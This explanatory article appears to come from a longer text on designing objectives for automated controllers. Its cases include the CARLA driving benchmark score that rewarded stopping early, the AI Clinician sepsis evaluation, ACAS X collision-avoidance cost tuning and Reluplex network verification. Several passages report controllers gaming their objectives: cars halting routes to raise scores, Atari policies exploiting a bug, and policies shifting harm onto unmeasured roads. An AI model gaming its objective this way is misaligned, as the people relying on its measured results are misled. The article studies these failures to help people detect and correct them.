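A driving benchmark showed how much a controller can gain by not finishing its job. Version 2.0 of the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition run in the CARLA simulator, used routes of around 10 km with about 100 difficult situations on each. Its score multiplied the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor, which CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* defines as

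$$P=\prod_j p_j^{\,n_j}$$

where $n_j$ is the number of infractions of type $j$ and $p_j$ is the factor for each one. A collision with another vehicle has a factor of 0.6. Consider a car that has one such collision per kilometre on a 10 km route:

| Stops after | Route completed | Penalty factor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 10% | 0.6 | 6.0 |
| 2 km | 20% | 0.36 | 7.2 |
| 5 km | 50% | 0.078 | 3.9 |
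| 10 km | 100% | 0.006 | 0.6 |

After 1 km, driving another kilometre doubles the completed distance, which outweighs a penalty that multiplies the score by 0.6. After 9 km, another kilometre adds only a ninth to the distance and brings the same penalty. The car scores 12 times as much by stopping after 2 km as by finishing, though it drives no better.

Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, worked out the general case. If $L$ is the length of the route in kilometres, $x$ the fraction completed and $I$ the penalty factor for an average kilometre, the expected score is approximately

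$$S(x)=100\,x\,I^{Lx}$$

which is highest at $x=-1/(L\ln I)$, or at the end of the route if that value exceeds 1. With their estimates of $L=10.295$ and $I=0.43$, the best fraction is 0.115, so their car should have stopped after 1.18 km. Finishing is best only if $I$ is above 0.907, which means losing less than about 9% of the score per kilometre.

Zimmerlin and colleagues programmed the car by hand to stop after 1.5 km. This cut the average share of each validation route it completed from 68.5% to 11.5%, but raised its score from 0.96 to 5.10 out of 100. A learner trained directly on this score would have the same incentive to stop early.

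Zimmerlin and colleagues concluded that all the good entries must have stopped early, deliberately or not, because none had completed more than 18.1% of its routes. Low completion is weak evidence of a deliberate strategy, since another system in their own tests completed only 1.4% without any programmed stop. But CARLA's organisers confirmed that participants had worked out the advantage of ending routes early, and they introduced version 2.1 in March 2025 with a new penalty factor. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* gives it as

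$$P=\frac{1}{1+\sum_j c_j n_j}$$

where $c_j$ is a coefficient for the severity of each type of infraction. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) describes the change as a strong incentive to complete the route. For the invented car, taking a coefficient of 1 for simplicity, finishing now scores 9.1 and stopping after 2 km scores 6.7.

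The incentive to stop can return when the danger is ahead. Suppose a car has driven the first half of its route without infractions and expects five collisions in the second half. With the same coefficient, it scores 50 by stopping halfway and about 17 by finishing. Zimmerlin and colleagues had proposed applying the old factors to infractions per kilometre rather than to their total. Under that formula, the car would score 50 by stopping and 77 by finishing.

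### Harm outside the count

The reward used to train Chae and colleagues' emergency brake did not penalise rear-end crashes. Suppose a fleet without such a brake hits 10 pedestrians a year and is rear-ended 10 times. With the brake, it hits 4 pedestrians and is rear-ended 15 times. Pedestrian collisions fall by 60%, but total collisions fall by only 5%. The brake may still be worth having, since being hit by a car usually injures a pedestrian more seriously than a rear-end crash injures a driver, but judging that requires the rear-end figures as well as the pedestrian ones.

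A controller can also move harm elsewhere. Pan and colleagues give the example of a city that measures speeds only on its motorways because monitoring every road would cost too much. A controller could then raise the measured speeds by pushing congestion onto local streets. In their simulation, one proxy counted speeds only near the merge. One of the researchers judged 9 of 16 policies trained on it problematic, after setting aside those that were hard to classify.

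Accidents that a controller causes among other road users are hard to count. If two drivers collide while swerving around a stopped robotaxi, the company's figures may never include the crash. To detect such crashes, an investigator would have to compare all crashes on those streets before and after the robotaxis arrived, and do the same for similar streets without robotaxis.

### Errors in the simulator and the data

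Pan and colleagues trained Atari policies to survive without shooting, and some learned to exploit a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level. The game's clock kept running, so these policies collected reward for surviving. Anyone watching the screen would have noticed, and the trick would not have worked in a version of the game without the bug.

Errors in historical data are harder to see. A policy trained on medical records cannot try a treatment and observe the result, so it relies on the outcomes of patients whose doctors chose that treatment for their own reasons. The best-known example is the AI Clinician, which recommends fluids and vasopressors for sepsis.

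*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes a treatment policy developed from 17,083 intensive care admissions. The objective gave 100 points if a patient was alive after 90 days and deducted 100 if not. Every four hours, the policy chose one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. Using records from 128 other hospitals, the researchers estimated the policy's value at 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' decisions. The policy recommended less fluid than doctors had given and would have had patients on vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%. According to *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), one estimate is that such systems could cut mortality from around 13% to around 5%.

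The estimate depended on importance sampling, which gives each past patient a weight according to how well the recorded treatment matches the policy:

$$w=\prod_{t}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{doctors}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

Here $a_t$ is the dose that the patient received in state $s_t$, and each $\pi$ is the probability of choosing that dose. If the new policy recommends exactly one dose in each state, a patient whose doctors chose a different dose even once gets a weight of zero. Even if the doctors had a 50% chance of agreeing with the policy each time, all 13 decisions in a typical stay would match for only one patient in 8,192.

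Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), who included three of the AI Clinician's creators, demonstrated this effect in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, months before the AI Clinician was published. They trained a similar policy on similar records and found that, on average, only 25 of 3,855 test patients kept any weight in the evaluation. Those 25 had stayed in intensive care for less than a third as long as the average patient. With one version of the method, never treating anybody appeared to be the best policy, because the estimate for it counted only patients who were well enough to have received neither treatment.

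Gottesman and colleagues also found that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors had treated nearly all such patients aggressively, and many had died. The algorithm had no records of very sick patients who received nothing, so it rated that untried option above aggressive treatment, which had known bad results.

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that giving no drugs also scored better than the doctors in most of the 500 versions that Komorowski and colleagues had built. They argued that the evaluation was unfair in hard cases, because a death despite good care counted against the doctors but hardly counted against a policy that would have done something different. They also objected to the four-hour intervals. Within one interval, a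 patient's blood pressure can collapse and then recover after a vasopressor. The record then shows normal pressure and a vasopressor, so a learner could conclude that patients with normal pressure need the drug.

When Jeter and colleagues built their own version, it recommended no treatment for one patient during hours of dangerously low blood pressure. They blamed this partly on the objective, which rewarded survival and ignored short-term signs such as blood pressure.

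Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that this version was a different system, trained on about 5,000 patients who had all received both treatments, and that one patient proves little. They also defended the objective, arguing that rewarding short-term improvements in blood pressure or urine output could create a new bad proxy, since trials had shown that such improvements can worsen survival. *Artificial intelligence in health care* supports them on one point, noting that a single blood pressure target increasingly looks inappropriate in sepsis.

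Their answers about the evaluation are less convincing. They agreed that the method uses only the healthiest patients to estimate the value of giving no drugs, but argued that their policy could not have benefited in the same way because it gave more vasopressors than doctors did. That shows that the policy had not simply learned to withhold treatment, but the patients whose treatment happened to match its advice could still have been atypical of the rest.

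They also reported that their patient model predicted a mortality of 22.47%, compared with an actual 22.5%. This simulation used the doctors' own choices, so it is weak evidence of what would happen under different ones. Finally, they noted that in 513 of the 750 patient states, more than 5% of past decisions had matched the recommended one. In the other 237 states, the recommendation was based on choices that doctors had made at most 5% of the time.

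Further evidence for the AI Clinician was that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched its advice. Gottesman and colleagues had found the same pattern for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so a large gap between the actual dose and almost any modest recommendation is associated with higher mortality.

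Komorowski and colleagues acknowledged that the system might have learned some wrong decisions, called it "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device and asked for prospective trials. Later experiments with doctors do not show whether it would save lives. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* tested how its advice changed doctors' prescriptions in 24 patient scenarios. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) compared physicians' choices on patient cases with experts' ratings of the possible treatments. Following advice or agreeing with experts more often does not necessarily mean that more patients survive. To test whether the advice saves lives, researchers would need to randomly assign real patients to care with or without it and compare deaths.

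### Bad objective or bad training

A controller can also behave badly because training failed. Zimmerlin and colleagues describe a car that had to use the oncoming lane to pass roadworks. It waited for a gap and pulled out correctly, but once the cones left the camera's view it did not return to its own lane, and it often hit an oncoming vehicle. The laser scanner still detected the cones, so the car had the information it needed. Its objective was to imitate a competent driver, and no part of that objective favoured staying in the wrong lane.

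The comparison that Knox and colleagues use to find loopholes can also show whether training or the objective is at fault, if the designer has an example of the wanted behaviour, perhaps from a human driver or a handwritten program. If the example scores higher on the controller's objective than the controller's behaviour does, training has failed to find the better behaviour. If the example scores lower, the objective is at fault, and better training will probably make the controller behave worse. In the merging experiment, joining the motorway scored lower than waiting on the ramp, so the objective was at fault. Both scores should be averaged over many runs, because a reckless manoeuvre can score well once by luck.

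Sometimes the objective and the controller are both at fault. The CARLA score was a bad objective because the learned car could raise it fivefold by stopping. But a rule-based planner with perfect knowledge of its surroundings completed 92% of the same routes and scored 40.2, far more than the learned car could get by stopping. A good enough driver would have no reason to stop, so this flaw mattered most for weak controllers, unlike the flaw in the merging proxy, which appeared only with larger networks.

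The comparison is fair only if the controller could have done what people wanted. In another of Zimmerlin and colleagues' scenarios, the car had to give way to an emergency vehicle coming from behind. The car had no rear camera, and its laser scanner could not distinguish an ambulance from other vehicles, so a better objective or more training would not have fixed the problem.

When nobody has an example of the desired behaviour, a designer can continue training and measure the outcome alongside the objective. If both improve, the controller probably needed more training. If the objective improves while the outcome gets worse, the objective is probably wrong. However, given the abrupt changes that Pan and colleagues observed, a small network's behaviour may not predict a larger one's.

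Repeating the training from different random starting points also helps distinguish a flawed objective from poor training. If a policy exploits a flaw in its objective, retraining will tend to produce the same exploit, while mistakes caused by poor training are more likely to vary. When Gottesman and colleagues changed only the random starting point of the step that sorts sepsis patients into groups, the new policies agreed with the original on 26% of treatment choices. This suggests that many of the recommendations came from chance effects of data processing and had little to do with the objective.

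Outcomes such as deaths or commute times may take too long to measure, so Pan and colleagues tried judging policies by their actions instead. They built several detectors that flagged a policy if its actions differed too much from those of a small network that people had already checked. Given one acceptable and one problematic policy, the detectors ranked the pair correctly between 45% and 89% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 50% for guessing. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task. The detectors would also flag a policy that had learned to drive much better than the small network, so a flag alone doesn't show that a policy is problematic.

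## Revising an objective after seeing what it produces: aircraft collision avoidance

A designer who finds a fault in an objective has to change it and optimise again, which may produce a different fault. Few developers publish this process. An exception is ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X), which MIT Lincoln Laboratory developed for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. ACAS X is the planned successor to TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System on today's airliners. In simulation, it was substantially safer than TCAS from the first round of tuning, but its engineers found the early versions unacceptable and spent 15 months changing the penalties in its objective.

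### From rules to costs

TCAS gives pilots two kinds of warning. A traffic advisory alerts them to another aircraft nearby, and a resolution advisory tells them how to avoid it, for example by climbing, descending or levelling off. The pilots fly the manoeuvre themselves. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains that TCAS extends both flight paths in straight lines to estimate how soon the aircraft will be closest and how far apart they will be. If both the time and the distance are small, it compares a climb with a descent, assuming that the pilot takes five seconds to respond, and picks the direction that gives more separation. Many handwritten rules then allow for sensor errors and variation in how pilots respond.

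In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, killing 71 people. TCAS had advised one crew to climb and the other to descend, but the first crew obeyed an air traffic controller who had told them to descend. Reversing the second crew's advisory would have prevented the collision, but TCAS's rules did not allow it.

Engineers later changed the rules to cover that situation, but such changes were slow. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that one revision of TCAS took nearly six years although it contained few changes. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010) reports that nobody could justify some of the rules any longer, and that correcting one part of the logic had unexpected effects on others. It proposes that engineers instead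 model the aircraft, sensors and pilots, assign a penalty to each bad outcome, and have a computer work out which advisory to issue and when. It also warns that engineers might not be able to understand the resulting logic by reading it, so the aviation community would have to gain confidence in the method that produced it.

The method produces a lookup table. ACAS X does not use a trained neural network or learn from experience, although researchers have since trained networks to imitate tables like the one it uses. It is still relevant to learned controllers because a computer calculated its decision rule from an objective and a model that engineers specified. Its faults are also easier to trace than those of most learned controllers. A neural network may behave badly because training failed, whereas the calculation behind the table finds the best policy for the stated objective and model,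 apart from some approximations. When the table gives bad advice, the likely cause is therefore the objective or the model.

### Working backwards from the collision

Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, published the costs of an early version in 2011:

| Event | Cost |
|---|---|
| Near mid-air collision | 1 |
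| Issuing an advisory | 0.01 |
| Strengthening it (for example, "climb faster") | 0.009 |
| Reversing it | 0.01 |
| Each second without an advisory | −0.000001 |

Taken alone, an advisory is therefore worthwhile only if it lowers the probability of a near mid-air collision by more than one percentage point. The tiny reward in the last row favors ending an advisory once the danger has passed.

Dynamic programming finds the policy with the lowest expected total cost by starting at the moment when the aircraft pass each other and working backwards:

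$$J_k(s,a)=C(s,a)+\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,\min_{a'}J_{k-1}(s',a')$$

$J_k(s,a)$ is the expected cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ with $k$ steps left. $C(s,a)$ is the immediate cost, and $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that $s'$ is the next state. The minimum means that the system will also choose the best action at the next step.

Suppose an aircraft will pass an intruder in two steps and will collide with it if they are then at the same level. With no advisory, at each step the aircraft stays at its present level with probability 0.6, moves up one level with probability 0.2, and moves down one level with probability 0.2. After a climb advisory, it rises one level at each step with probability 0.9 and otherwise stays where it is. A collision carries a penalty of 1, and an advisory carries a one-time penalty of 0.01. Positions below the intruder mirror those above it, with a descent in place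 of a climb.

| Steps left | Position | Cost with no advisory | Cost with a climb advisory | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Same level | 0.6 | 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.11 | Climb |
| 1 | One level above | 0.2 | 0.01 | Climb |
| 1 | Two levels above | 0 | 0.01 | No advisory |
| 2 | Same level | 0.6 × 0.11 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.07 | 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.02 | Climb |
| 2 | One level above | 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.11 = 0.028 | 0.01 | Climb |
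| 2 | Two levels above | 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002 | 0.01 | No advisory |

The rows for two steps left use the best costs from the rows for one step left. For instance, an aircraft one level above the intruder that receives no advisory will stay there (best cost 0.01), sink to the intruder's level (0.11) or rise out of danger (0).

If engineers raise the penalty for an advisory to 0.15, the best action with two steps left and the aircraft one level above is to wait, because issuing nothing has an expected penalty of 0.14 and a climb has one of 0.15. One time in five, the aircraft drifts up and never needs an advisory, but waiting also carries a 2% chance of a collision that an immediate climb would have avoided. Nobody wrote a rule about waiting, and an engineer who saw only the new penalty might not have predicted this behavior.

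The real problem needs as many as 10 million states, which describe the aircraft's positions and speeds and any advisory in force. Because advisories affect only vertical motion, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer could keep the calculation manageable by splitting it in two. They calculated the vertical costs for each possible time until the aircraft come close horizontally, and separately calculated how likely each time was. According to Kochenderfer and colleagues, a desktop computer could produce the table in about ten minutes. The table takes up about 300 megabytes, and the aircraft looks up values in it once a second.

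At one point in a simulated encounter, the expected costs were 0.044 for a descent, 0.046 for no advisory and 0.055 for a climb, so the optimised logic issued a descend advisory. TCAS issued the same advisory six seconds later, and the simulated aircraft had a near mid-air collision.

### When the model of the pilot is wrong

Engineers specify a model of how pilots respond as well as the costs. In a simplified example from Kochenderfer and colleagues, the best action was to issue no advisory during the last five seconds before a potential collision, whatever the aircraft's position. The model assumed that every pilot takes exactly five seconds to respond, so an advisory in that period could not change the outcome but still had a cost. When the model allows for some immediate responses, advisories appear in those last seconds too. The model used for ACAS X assigns probabilities to many different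 delays.

The same illustration contained another gap, which surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years. When the two aircraft were at nearly the same altitude, the logic sometimes delayed its advisory. The first gap came from a false assumption, but this delay turned out to be sensible, because the aircraft might soon drift apart, and an advisory given too early might send the pilot in the wrong direction and need reversing. An engineer therefore cannot classify a strange-looking region of the table as a fault just because TCAS did something else.

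Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer measured the effect of a wrong assumption about how pilots respond. They optimised one version for pilots who always respond after a fixed delay and another for pilots who have a one-in-six chance of starting to respond each second, and who may ignore later changes to the advisory. They then simulated half a million encounters with each kind of pilot.

| Near mid-air collisions per 100,000 encounters | Pilots with a fixed delay | Pilots with a random delay |
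|---|---|---|
| Logic optimised for a fixed delay | 5.8 | 14.0 |
| Logic optimised for a random delay | 5.9 | 7.2 |
| TCAS | 11.3 | 26.9 |

The version that assumed a fixed delay had 142% more near mid-air collisions when pilots' delays were random. The other version performed about as well with predictable pilots and much better with unpredictable ones. Both versions of the optimised logic outperformed TCAS throughout, even when the pilot model was badly wrong.

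Real pilots may differ from both models. The Air Current, an aviation news service, reports 2025 FAA figures in which 65% of pilots comply with climb advisories and 70% with descend advisories, with much lower rates near the ground. In the random-delay model, about 97% of pilots start responding within 20 seconds if the first advisory stays unchanged. The model represents slow pilots well, but hardly represents those who see the other aircraft, judge the advisory unnecessary and do not follow it.

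### Nine rounds of tuning

After each round of optimisation, the Lincoln Laboratory team compared ACAS X with TCAS in two main sets of simulations. They estimated safety using millions of encounters generated from a statistical model based on nine months of US radar data. They assessed the effect on normal flying by replaying more than 100,000 recorded encounters from 21 busy areas around airports. They then ranked the shortcomings, worked out which parts of the cost function were responsible, changed those parts and recalculated the table.

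The main measure of safety was the risk ratio, the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. Holland and colleagues report that all nine versions did much better than TCAS on this measure, so the team could have stopped after the first version if it had considered only accidents.

That first version had nearly five times as many reversals as TCAS. In one encounter, it reversed its advisory ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the encounter. The pilots would have heard a rapid series of orders to climb and descend. With the costs published in 2011, ten reversals would add only 0.1 to the total, a tenth of the cost of a near mid-air collision. When a system recalculates every second, each reversal can be justified on its own as new measurements shift the balance between climbing and descending. But a cost for each reversal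 does not capture well whether a crew can follow the whole sequence.

The first three versions also issued fewer advisories than TCAS overall, but more of the disruptive ones that order a pilot to climb or descend. Judged only by total advisories, they would have looked better than TCAS, even though crews and controllers had to handle more unplanned altitude changes. The engineers changed the cost function to address each problem.

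| Problem in early rounds | Change to the costs | Final version compared with TCAS |
|---|---|---|
| More disruptive climbs and descents than TCAS | Raised the cost of advisories in general, and added a cost that grows with the difference between the advised vertical speed and the current one | 28% fewer |
| Nearly five times as many reversals | Raised the cost of a reversal, and made any further reversal in the same encounter infinitely costly | 65% fewer |
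| 54% more advisories to cross the other aircraft's altitude | Adjusted the costs to favour crossings only in encounters that met set criteria | 53% fewer |

The new term for vertical speed assigns different costs to advisories that previously had similar ones. If a descending pilot already intends to level off, an advisory to level off requires little change, whereas an advisory to climb requires a large one. The optimisation therefore replaced many climb and descend advisories with milder ones.

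The infinite cost makes the ban on a second reversal a constraint. The engineers accepted any collision that a second reversal would have prevented so that crews would never receive a long run of contradictory orders.

The final version of ACAS X had a risk ratio of 1.48%, compared with 3.60% for TCAS. For every 1,000 near mid-air collisions that would happen with no system, about 15 would happen with ACAS X and 36 with TCAS. These totals include induced near mid-air collisions, which happen only because pilots follow the system's advice. The induced part of the risk ratio fell by half, from 1.62% to 0.81%.

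Holland and colleagues' summary table lists 59% fewer advisories and 65% fewer reversals than TCAS, but the text of their paper gives 50% and 68%. For encounters in which one aircraft levels off 1,000 feet from another, the table lists 71% fewer advisories and 55% fewer corrective ones, while the text gives 55% fewer advisories and 76% fewer disruptive ones. Both sets of figures show an improvement, but its size is less certain than a single percentage suggests.

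ACAS X did worse than TCAS on one measure, strengthening its advisories 6% more often. This was because the revised objective favoured starting with the mildest advisory that seemed safe and strengthening it if necessary. TCAS tends to start with a stronger advisory and weaken it later. In the replayed encounters, it weakened a climb or descend advisory to a level-off more than 9,200 times, compared with 14 times for ACAS X. The team had required ACAS X to match or beat TCAS on every measure, but they attributed this increase to the gentler first advisories and did not treat it as a failure. That seems reasonable, although it means the final decision depended on judgement as well as on the agreed measures.

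### Parallel runways

Changing the penalties in the objective could not fix every problem. At some airports, two aircraft land side by side on runways that may be only 700 feet apart. An earlier evaluation by Kochenderfer and colleagues found that ACAS X issued 38% more advisories than TCAS in these parallel approaches (37% by the article's counts, 10,363 against 7,580), although it issued 40% fewer in total. They attributed the increase to the model used in the optimisation, which did not represent parallel approaches explicitly. Developers had left these approaches out because they carry little risk unless somebody makes a mistake.

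A system that models an aircraft's future path as partly random may classify a neighbour at such close range as a threat. The crews know that both aircraft intend to fly straight to their own runways, but the table cannot represent that intention. Raising the penalty for advisories everywhere would reduce false alarms on parallel approaches, but it would also delay advisories in encounters where no such plan keeps the aircraft apart.

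The team therefore made a separate version for the procedure, called ACAS Xo. In *Collision Avoidance System Optimization for Closely Spaced Parallel Operations through Surrogate Modeling*, Smith (2013) tuned its costs with an automated search. Because testing each set of costs requires many simulations, the search used a quick statistical approximation to predict which sets were worth testing. Smith reports that the tuned version was safer than TCAS and issued fewer unnecessary advisories. The crew selects the aircraft on the neighbouring approach, and the system applies the special costs to that aircraft while the general version, ACAS Xa, continues to protect against all others. This selection gives the system the missing information about intent, but it also adds a new way to fail, because someone could select the wrong aircraft.

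### Finding out what people want, or passing the test

A developer who repeatedly changes an objective until the results look good may be learning what people want, or may only be fitting the objective to one set of tests. The ACAS X record contains evidence of both.

The team already knew that pilots disliked reversals and altitude crossings, because pilots had said so while TCAS was being developed. The tuning rounds showed that the costs did not yet reflect this dislike. The engineers learned more by examining hundreds of encounters individually. They concluded, for example, that a reversal was acceptable only if the other aircraft had manoeuvred after the first advisory and created a new danger. Otherwise, the system should have given a better advisory at the start. A count of reversals would not have revealed this distinction. When the team identified a bad pattern, they defined it in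 general terms and searched all the encounters for it automatically to measure how often it occurred.

The team used the recordings both to choose changes and to measure the results, and Holland and colleagues do not describe a separate set for a final test. There is little danger of fitting the costs too closely to individual recordings, because a cost function has few adjustable numbers compared with a neural network, and a small set of costs could not encode the details of 100,000 encounters. The larger danger is what the recordings omit. They came from a programme that monitors TCAS advisories, so they contain encounters in which TCAS had issued one. They offer little chance to discover situations in which only ACAS X would intervene, which probably makes ACAS X look better than it should when comparing how often the two systems alert.

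The recordings were also American. About half of the TCAS advisories recorded in US terminal areas came from aircraft that were deliberately flying with 500 feet of vertical separation in good visibility, and the team tuned ACAS X not to alert in many of these encounters. Other countries rarely use that procedure, so the improvement would matter less there. The team also checked safety with a European encounter model, and the SESAR Joint Undertaking, a European air traffic research programme, developed its own framework for assessing whether ACAS Xa was acceptable in Europe. New data from a different region are a better test of whether the objective reflects what pilots want than a tenth round on the old recordings would have been.

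Risk ratios vary between evaluations too. The 2012 article reported risk ratios of 8.96% for TCAS and 4.8% for ACAS X. The TCAS figure was two and a half times the one published a year later. Changes to ACAS X cannot explain a different result for TCAS, so the simulated encounters or pilots had probably changed. The Air Current now says ACAS X reduces the risk of a mid-air collision by 20%, compared with 59% in the 2013 paper, but does not explain how the 20% figure was calculated. The finding that ACAS X is safer than TCAS is more consistent across these evaluations than the size of the improvement.

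### Approved but hardly used

The FAA's technical standard for ACAS Xa and Xo took effect in February 2020. It sets minimum requirements for the equipment, but each manufacturer must still get its own product approved. In March 2022 the FAA stopped accepting applications for new TCAS II designs. *Collision Avoidance Systems* (Maggard, 2023), an FAA presentation, reported that no manufacturer had yet applied for ACAS X certification. The Air Current wrote in 2026 that the FAA had still not certified any commercial version.

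European regulators approved ACAS Xa for their airspace in March 2025, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness. The federation also says the system is already replacing TCAS II on commercial aircraft, which is hard to reconcile with The Air Current's account. In October 2026, *Safety is Built In, Not Assumed* (Morast, 2026) still treated TCAS as the equipment to build on and recommended combining it with ADS-B In, which receives the satellite-based positions that other aircraft broadcast. So the published evidence for ACAS X comes mostly from simulation, with no long record of airline service to confirm it.

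Interest in the system grew after 29 January 2025, when an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided at about 300 feet near Washington. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) attributes the 67 deaths partly to failures by the FAA and the Army in airspace design and risk management. The jet's TCAS gave its crew a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the collision but no resolution advisory, because TCAS does not issue these to a descending aircraft below 900 feet.

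Wagner (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, presented the NTSB's simulations of the accident with newer equipment. ACAS Xa on the jet would have given a traffic advisory eight seconds earlier. It would not have given an instruction to climb, because it has the same height limits as TCAS. Neal Suchy, the FAA's programme manager, makes the same point about both systems in FlightGlobal's *Collision-avoidance*. When the investigators lowered the limit to 300 feet in their simulations, the risk of a near mid-air collision fell by more than 90%. ACAS Xr, a helicopter version still in development, reduced the risk by more than half with no change to the jet's equipment.

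The height limit is a fixed rule that remained after the nine rounds of tuning. Its designers accepted less protection near the ground in return for fewer nuisance alerts, the same kind of trade-off that the cost function encodes elsewhere. But they made that choice decades ago, when transponders could not distinguish an aircraft in flight from one waiting on a runway. Developers kept the limit in ACAS Xa to match what pilots had learned with TCAS. Because both systems had the limit, comparing them could not reveal the weakness in protection near the ground.

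The Air Current reports that experts at the NTSB's hearing generally thought ACAS Xa might identify real threats near the ground better than TCAS does, but that an aircraft about to land may be unable to climb fast enough to follow an advisory. Lowering the limit would also require crews who fly aircraft with both systems to learn two sets of limits. The industry would need to revise its technical standard, which could further delay the first products.

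The NTSB recommended that the FAA require ACAS X on all aircraft that now carry TCAS, and that it lower the height limits. A House bill, the ALERT Act, would instead have a committee consider requiring ACAS Xa and have the FAA evaluate whether lower limits are feasible. The NTSB says the bill does not fully implement its recommendations. The Senate's ROTOR Act focuses on ADS-B In and asks the FAA for a plan to introduce ACAS X. *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill* (Ryan, 2026) reported that in July 2026 the NTSB was still pressing the two chambers to reconcile their bills.

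## Proving properties of the trained controller

ACAS Xu, a version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft, advises turns instead of climbs and descents. Its lookup table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concern about memory on certified avionics hardware. Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks, totalling less than 3 megabytes, as a possible replacement. Engineers had tested earlier systems in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but no number of simulations covers every combination of position and speed. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to prove properties of these networks that hold for all such combinations.

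### Replacing an outcome with a property

A solver needs a statement that relates the network's inputs to its outputs. "Few near mid-air collisions" can't be proved from the network alone, because the number also depends on other aircraft, sensors and how often encounters happen. The five inputs to each ACAS Xu network are the distance $\rho$ to the intruder, the direction $\theta$ to the intruder, the intruder's heading $\psi$ relative to the aircraft's own, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks to use. The network scores five advisories (clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right), and the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

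One property that Katz and colleagues checked is that when the intruder is directly ahead, the network never advises "clear of conflict". Let $X$ be the set of inputs that count as "directly ahead", with a fixed range for each of the five. If $y_i(x)$ is the score of advisory $i$ for input $x$, the property is

$$\text{for every } x\in X:\qquad y_{\text{clear}}(x)>\min_{i\neq\text{clear}}y_i(x)$$

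A counterexample is any $x$ in $X$ for which "clear of conflict" scores no higher than the other four advisories.

A proof shows that the property holds without exception, which testing cannot do. But the property does not ensure that the network prevents collisions. A network that always advised a strong left turn would satisfy it, even when turning left led into the intruder. To rule out that network, engineers need further properties that limit unnecessary turns. Katz and colleagues checked ten properties in all, including some about inconsistent advice within a region and strong turns when vertical separation is large. A network could satisfy all ten and still have more collisions than the table it replaced, because the properties cover only some regions and do not address how a whole encounter unfolds.

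### A proof by hand

Each unit in these networks computes a weighted sum $z$ of its inputs and outputs $\max(0,z)$. For any fixed combination of active units (output above zero) and inactive ones, the network is linear, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear inequalities, can quickly search for a counterexample. But 300 units have $2^{300}$ such combinations, too many to check one by one.

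Katz and colleagues illustrate their method on a network with two units:

$$h_1=\max(0,x),\qquad h_2=\max(0,-x),\qquad y=h_1+h_2$$

With these equations, $y$ is the absolute value of $x$. The paper describes the output as always equal to the input, which is true only when $x$ is not negative. Suppose $x$ is an intruder's distance in kilometres to the right of the aircraft's track, with negative values for the left. The property to prove is that if $x$ is between −1 and 1, then $y$ is at most 1. The solver looks for a counterexample, an $x$ in that range with $y>1$.

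1. Each unit outputs something between 0 and 1, so $y$ is between 0 and 2. This does not rule out a counterexample.
2. Suppose the first unit is active, so $x\ge 0$. Then $h_1=x$ and $h_2=0$, which gives $y=x\le 1$. There is no counterexample here.
3. Suppose the first unit is inactive, so $x\le 0$. Then $h_1=0$ and $h_2=-x$, which gives $y=-x\le 1$. There is no counterexample here either.

These two cases cover every input, so the property is true. The solver had to split on only one unit, because fixing the first also fixed the second. If the property had required $y\le 0.8$, step 2 would have left values of $x$ between 0.8 and 1. The solver could then have returned $x=0.9$ as a counterexample, which anyone could check by running the network.

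Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues built, puts off splitting for as long as it can. It starts with every value at zero, which satisfies all the equations but may leave some values outside their limits. It then corrects one fault at a time, although each correction may break an equation that held before. In their example, it looks for an $x$ between 0 and 1 that makes $y$ at least 0.5 and at most 1:

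| Correction | $x$ | Unit 1 total | Unit 1 output | Unit 2 total | Unit 2 output | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start with zeros | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Raise $y$ to its lower limit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Make the outputs add up to $y$ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Match unit 1's total to its output | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Match $x$ to unit 1's total | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
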